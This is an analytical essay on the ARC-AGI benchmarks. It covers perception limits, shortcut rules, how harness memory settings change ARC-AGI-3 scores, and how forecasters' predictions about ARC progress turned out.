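A language model normally receives an ARC grid as rows of digits. To recognize a vertical line, it has to connect digits that are far apart in the text. Mikel Bober-Irizar (2024), in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, argues that this explains many of the models' failures. He took tasks that o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had solved on its first try, and duplicated every row and column, so that a ten-by-ten grid became twenty by twenty. A person would find the two versions about equally hard, but o1-mini consistently failed on the enlarged one.

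The test is imperfect because enlarging a grid can change the rule slightly, for example from "move one cell to the right" to "move two". But a lack of reasoning ability does not explain why a model would solve a puzzle and then fail on a larger copy of it.

In *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu, Cy and colleagues treat each puzzle as an image to be turned into another image and train a vision network from scratch on ARC data, without a language model. With test-time training, an ensemble of these networks reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the average crowd worker. A system with no knowledge of language can therefore solve many of the benchmark's puzzles if it handles spatial relationships well.

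If poor perception kept scores down in 2024, as the perception objection holds, then that year's models reasoned better than their scores suggested, and sceptics were wrong to read those scores as a lack of reasoning. Some of the later rise must then come from better handling of grids, so enthusiasts were wrong to attribute all of it to better reasoning. The objection has little force against the current leading models, which play games on grids of 64 by 64 cells.

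### Right answers from the wrong rules

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 score only the output grid, not how the solver arrived at it. Suppose that in every example of a puzzle, only the largest shape remains in the output, and that shape also happens to have the highest colour number. A model that reads digits could use the rule "keep the highest number". If the largest shape in the test input also has the highest number, the model gets full marks without any concept of size.

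Mitchell, Claas Beger and colleagues looked for such shortcuts using ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Their preliminary study, *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, asked o3 to solve each puzzle and state the rule it used. The researchers scored its answer grid and its rule separately. They varied whether o3 received digits or pictures, how much reasoning effort it used, and whether it could use Python.

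The full paper, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), extends this to other models. When the puzzles came as text, some models matched people's share of correct grids, but their stated rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did and often relied on surface features. When the puzzles came as pictures, the share of correct grids dropped sharply, but many of the stated rules were still right and the models failed to apply them. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' ability to abstract with text and understate it with pictures. The picture results also support Bober-Irizar, since a model that states the right rule but draws the wrong grid is failing at something other than finding the rule.

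A model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer, which is one reason for caution. People also explain their own choices badly, though in this study they did better than the models. An unintended rule that works on both the examples and a new test input is not always worse than the intended one.

Shortcuts are harder to sustain in ARC-AGI-3, where a player with a false belief about the controls soon wastes moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the notes Astra kept while playing. For each game, Astra invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism. Such notes could mislead in the same way as a stated rule, but Astra also won the games efficiently, which it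 could hardly have done if it had badly misunderstood how they worked.

### Memory and the harness

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' reasoning logs with a winning strategy for each game, to find out where the reasoning went wrong. OpenAI then looked at similar logs from GPT-5.6 Sol and came to a different diagnosis. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames much of the confusion on two features of the official harness:

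- After every move, it discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.
- Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair.

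Five weeks later, the two sides had a much larger gap to argue about. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, with the standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible notes, which carry over to the next move.

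Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the first score comes from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. But the title overstates the harness's role. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, and that gain came from the model. With memory preserved, scores rose from Sol's 38.3% on the public games to Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private ones.

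Testing with the adapter also gives a fairer comparison with people, because human players remember the reasons for their earlier moves. A person would presumably do worse too under the standard harness. ARC Prize defends that harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to cope with it, which may be true. It now publishes both scores.

Some harnesses add far more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes one called Schema, which makes a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. The procedure used more reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which inflates the total slightly. More importantly,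 Schema gives the model a method of investigation, which a harness that only preserves the model's own reasoning does not. Some of the credit for knowing how to approach an unfamiliar game therefore belongs to Schema's designers.

Astra's action efficiency is harder to dismiss as evidence of general reasoning. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. It still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

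People are still far more cost-efficient. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The action count also leaves out anything done before the game starts, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would get full credit for learning a new one quickly.

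## How have forecasters used the results, and how did their predictions fare?

When Chollet and Knoop launched ARC Prize in June 2024, they claimed that progress towards AGI had stalled and that only new ideas would restart it. They took the fact that the benchmark was still unsolved as evidence. Others expected language models to solve it soon, with a little help. Both groups gave dates or probabilities for some of these beliefs. The founders were good at predicting what existing models would fail at, but not how long the failures would last.

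### The dispute of June 2024

In the podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, released on launch day, the host Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the following year's biggest language model would not saturate the benchmark. Chollet answered that a bigger model only has more stored patterns to retrieve, which makes it more skilled but not more intelligent. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and he called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. Knoop expected the benchmark to last for years.

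Patel pointed to earlier tests such as MMLU and MATH, whose creators had also meant them to stay hard for years. Scores on those tests rose slowly at first, then quickly approached the maximum. He also said that researchers who believed in scaling accepted that models would need some way to adapt or to think for longer, perhaps through reinforcement learning, but thought this would be easy to add to a large model. Chollet disagreed, calling this addition "everything" and "the important part."

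Both sides therefore agreed that the models of 2024 lacked something, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to add. Six months later the o3 preview scored 87.5%, which supports the view of Patel's researchers on the difficulty. Chollet was right that the missing part mattered, since direct prompting had raised scores only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o.

Chollet had allowed an exception, saying that a high score would mean little if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained the preview on about 300 public ARC tasks but gave no further details, so it is unclear whether the exception applies.

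### Greenblatt's probabilities

A few days after the interview, Ryan Greenblatt published the program-writing method described earlier. In Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), the argument against Chollet takes the form of three claims that cannot all be true:

- A system needs to do at least a little learning on each puzzle to get a score of around 50%.
- Picking the best of about 6,000 candidate programs is not learning.
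- Language models never learn while they are answering.

Greenblatt rejects the third claim. Six thousand random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must already have used each puzzle's examples to work out roughly what it required. Somebody could instead reject the first claim, arguing that brute force also scores well on ARC-AGI-1. Greenblatt replies that this objection applies much less to a method that tries so few programs.

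The post also gives five probabilities, and few other predictions about ARC are as precise. "Crowd worker" here means a typical Amazon Mechanical Turk worker, whom Greenblatt guessed would score about 70%. LeGris and colleagues later measured a score of 64% with three attempts.

| Prediction | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers with a year, $10 million of compute and the ability to fine-tune GPT-4o could beat the crowd worker for under $100 a puzzle | 70% | Cannot be scored |
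| The same team could reach 85% | 35% | Cannot be scored |
| Greenblatt's method would beat the crowd worker if run on a next-generation model with much better vision | 60% | Cannot be scored |
| The same combination would reach 85% | 30% | Cannot be scored |
| Next-generation models will be able to raise ARC scores substantially | 80% | Held |

The first four predictions depend on particular experiments, and none of the results described so far meets their conditions. The o3 preview came close to meeting the first, but OpenAI did not disclose how it had built the model. Greenblatt's figures look cautious in hindsight, because by July 2026 general-purpose models were scoring 97.5% without sampling thousands of programs.

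Greenblatt also measured how the score grew with the number of programs. Each doubling added about three percentage points, so reaching 70% would have taken roughly two million programs per puzzle. Extending the trend to 100 million programs gives about 85%, close to the estimate in the 2024 report. A forecast based on this trend would have put the cost of reaching 85% at millions of dollars, but it would have assumed that the model stayed the same, and the model changed.

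### Was survival evidence of a stall?

In the 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues conclude that there is "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist", because the benchmark remained unsolved after five months of scrutiny despite a $600,000 grand prize. The report describes the situation as of 5 December 2024. OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later, and the January revision of the report kept the sentence.

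The inference holds only if anyone with a solution would probably have entered it. The rules capped computing power and required winners to publish their code, which MindsAI had declined to do. Chollet and colleagues themselves write that prizes of this kind would not persuade large companies to share. A company with a solution could have stayed out, so the unclaimed prize was weak evidence about what the companies had. It was much better evidence that nobody had a public solution that was cheap to run, which remained true throughout 2025.

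Chollet and colleagues also blame the slow rise in scores before 2024 on a lack of progress towards AGI. Another possible explanation is that few people were working on ARC. Knoop told Patel that very few people in his network had heard of it, and Chollet said that researchers flock to a benchmark only after somebody has made initial progress on it. Greenblatt needed about six days of work to get GPT-4o from single digits to above 40%, which suggests that a good deal of ability had gone unused. The evidence does support the narrower claim that making language models bigger and prompting them directly did little to raise ARC scores.

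### Predictions and outcomes

| Date | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2024 | Chollet: a language model is unlikely to reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | o3 preview reached 87.5% after six months | Failed |
| Jun 2024 | Knoop: ARC will take years to solve | Six months for o3; two and a half years for a competition entry to pass 85%, on ARC-AGI-2 | Failed for commercial models, held for the competition |
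| Dec 2024 | 2024 report: every frontier system will adopt program synthesis and test-time search within 12 to 24 months | Reasoning models became standard | Largely held |
| Dec 2024 | 2024 report: test-time training or a derivative will become popular in products from 2026 | No clear sign among the leading ARC systems | Not borne out so far |
| Dec 2024 | Chollet: o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | The released o3 scored 2.9% | Held |
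| Jan 2026 | 2025 report: mainly engineering stands between competitors and 85% | Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | Held |
| Jan 2026 | 2025 report: closing the efficiency gap needs new science | The winner scored 91.25% on the same hardware as in 2025 | Failed on computing cost, open on learning |
| Jan 2026 | 2025 report: AI will produce early scientific results in well-covered fields within 12 to 24 months | AI proved dozens of theorems in 2026 | Held |
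| Jan 2026 | 2025 report: efficient adaptation that yields "paradigm-shifting innovation" is science fiction | No agreed test | Cannot be scored |
| Feb 2026 | Chollet: models will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | 99.9% after five months with a provider adapter; 79% after eight months with the standard harness | Too slow with the adapter, undecided without it |
| Before Mar 2026 | ARC Prize: people will stay ahead on action efficiency | GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | Failed |

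Some of these verdicts depend on definitions. Chollet could defend his first prediction by saying that o3 was not a language model in the sense he meant, because he thought it searched through chains of thought. But Patel had raised the possibility of adding such abilities to a language model, and Chollet had insisted that this would not be straightforward.

The prediction about test-time search extended an existing trend. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* had already compared the gains that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, got from extra computing with those from Greenblatt's method. The prediction was also loosely worded. Chollet and colleagues count a long chain of thought as a kind of program, but under a stricter definition of search the outcome would be uncertain, because companies rarely disclose how their models work.

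The 2024 report predicted that test-time training would become the main way language models handle unfamiliar tasks. In 2026, Frieder's agents and OpenAI's models relied instead on written notes and preserved reasoning, which leave the weights unchanged. The prediction has no end date, so it could still come true.

In the 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues forecast accuracy and efficiency separately. On efficiency, Chen's entry won in 2026 within a budget that works out to about $0.42 per task, less than a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people on the easier ARC-AGI-1. The cost gap therefore closed without any obvious new science.

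It is still unclear how efficiently the models learn, because the companies do not disclose how much practice they have had. Efficiency can also be measured by energy use. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per ARC-AGI-3 game. Astra's best run cost roughly half a million times as much, although that price also covers hardware and profit.

The line about science fiction describes AI in January 2026 and gives no date or threshold. AI systems have since produced so much mathematics that the line now seems too dismissive, but a defender can always say that a given proof was not paradigm-shifting or that the system was not efficient.

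### How Chollet's expectations changed

In June 2024, Chollet thought that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by starting a rush into language models and ending the open publication of research. After the o3 result, he wrote for ARC Prize that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". He still said that o3 was not AGI, because it failed some very easy tasks. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

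A year later, Chollet had not changed his mind about training. The abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) begins, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." By February 2026, he nonetheless expected ARC-AGI-3 to last only about a year, and less if companies targeted it.

Astra's result in September came even faster. In a Hacker News thread that opens with a comment by intenex, other users quote Chollet as saying that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise many people. One user replies that six months instead of a year is hardly a surprise. That is fair for this one forecast, which was much closer than the ones from 2024.

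Chollet has changed his theory much less than his expectations about timing. He has held throughout that pretraining alone does not produce general intelligence, and reasoning models add something to pretraining, so their success is compatible with his theory. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, similarly regards Astra's compact notes on the games as vindication of his campaign for AI that uses symbolic models of the world. He adds that the score is not proof of AGI and expects many failures on open-ended tasks. Both men may be right about the mechanism, but their theories did not help anyone predict when the success would come.

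### What other people did with the scores

Knoop had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Greenblatt understood this to be because Knoop thought language models would not scale to AGI. If so, a mistake about ARC could lead to a mistake about regulation. On policy, Greenblatt argued that each sign that scaling works should make people more cautious.

In the same post, Greenblatt recommended against using ARC to track progress towards AI that could transform the economy. Greenblatt thought that a few people could raise the score a lot by tuning a system for the puzzles, with no benefit to more realistic work, and that poor vision held models back more on ARC than it would elsewhere. Greenblatt preferred tests of whether AI can do the work of research scientists and engineers, such as those by the evaluation organisation METR.

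In the play-money prediction market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, one trader cited test-time training and bought "yes" at 54%. Chollet and colleagues confirmed that the prize was not claimed. This one trade doesn't show what other traders expected. The outcome also depended on the competition's rules, so a trader could have predicted AI progress correctly and still lost the bet. o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in time but could not enter the competition, and the 2025 prize required 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

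In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted the new model's general brilliance with its "scandalous" 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap was real, but Astra closed most of it within two months. intenex, by contrast, thought Astra's near-perfect score, together with personal experience of recent models, was enough to call it AGI. ARC Prize had already said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI.

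Forecasters who looked at evidence other than ARC also underestimated the speed of AI progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions that its author made in January. By early March, a prediction about the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative. The author later thought that another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had also proved wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous.

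### How far should one result move a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that current methods will lead to AGI within five years. A model then passes a new version of ARC-AGI soon after its release. The forecaster judges that such a pass had a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. The updated probability is

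(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 46%.

Now suppose the developer had trained the model on many similar puzzles. A pass would then have been likely even if the hypothesis were false, so the forecaster raises 0.4 to 0.7:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 33%.

The score is the same in both cases, but the targeted training removes most of its value as evidence. It also makes a failure weaker evidence. A failure would have cut the forecaster's 30% to 12.5% with the first set of numbers, but only to 22% with the second.

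ARC Prize has tended to treat failures as informative and to warn against reading much into a pass. A failure can be stronger evidence than a pass, but it can count against a hypothesis only if a pass would have counted at least somewhat in its favour.

Passes on the three versions of the benchmark are not independent evidence, since the same few companies passed all three with closely related models. A forecaster who mistakenly treated them as independent, and made the first, stronger update for each, would go from 30% to 77%.

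### Is a shorter time to saturation a sign of faster progress?

Taking 85% as a common threshold, commercial models passed each version of ARC-AGI sooner than the one before:

| Version | Released | Model at 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | o3 preview, Dec 2024 | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, by Jul 2026 | At most 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | Mar 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | Five months |
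| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Mar 2026 | None by Nov 2026 | More than eight months |

The trend toward each version lasting less time is weaker than it looks, because ARC-AGI-1 attracted little attention for most of its first five years. If we count its lifetime from the start of the prize in June 2024, it lasted six months, compared with up to sixteen for ARC-AGI-2 and five for ARC-AGI-3, and there is no trend. The relaxed human baseline also made high scores on ARC-AGI-3 easier to reach.

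Even a steady decline in how long each version lasts could mean either that AI is improving quickly or that the designers set new versions only slightly beyond what current models can do. Launch scores don't help distinguish these explanations, because all three versions started near zero, and a score near zero doesn't show how close models are to solving the tasks.

Steady improvement in a model's accuracy on each step of a puzzle can produce a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise in its score, much like the pattern Patel described in 2024. For example, if a puzzle takes ten steps and any mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of such puzzles. At 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

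Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in the spring of 2026. By September, Astra had scored near 100%. Three versions are too few to predict when AGI will arrive, but they show that a very low score at launch is a poor reason to expect a benchmark to stay difficult for long.

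The top models have saturated ARC-AGI-3, but others still score low. In ARC Prize's results for October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 0.42%, though all three score above 57% on ARC-AGI-2. Differences in harness may exaggerate their gap to the leaders, but ARC-AGI-3 can still be used to distinguish these three models from one another.

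### ARC-AGI-4

The next version is meant to test "open-ended innovation", according to Case and Danger. In September 2026, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate both this and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. A test of innovation would presumably have to reward good ideas that its designers had not thought of, which are much harder to score automatically than progress through a game.

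ARC-AGI-4 may also change what a low score means. Low scores on the earlier versions were striking because ordinary people could do the tasks with no training. Most people do not produce innovations on demand in a 90-minute session, so a low score on ARC-AGI-4 might not reveal a gap between people and machines. A high score, though, would be more direct evidence than any puzzle result that AI can do the work of researchers, which is what Greenblatt wanted benchmarks to test in 2024.
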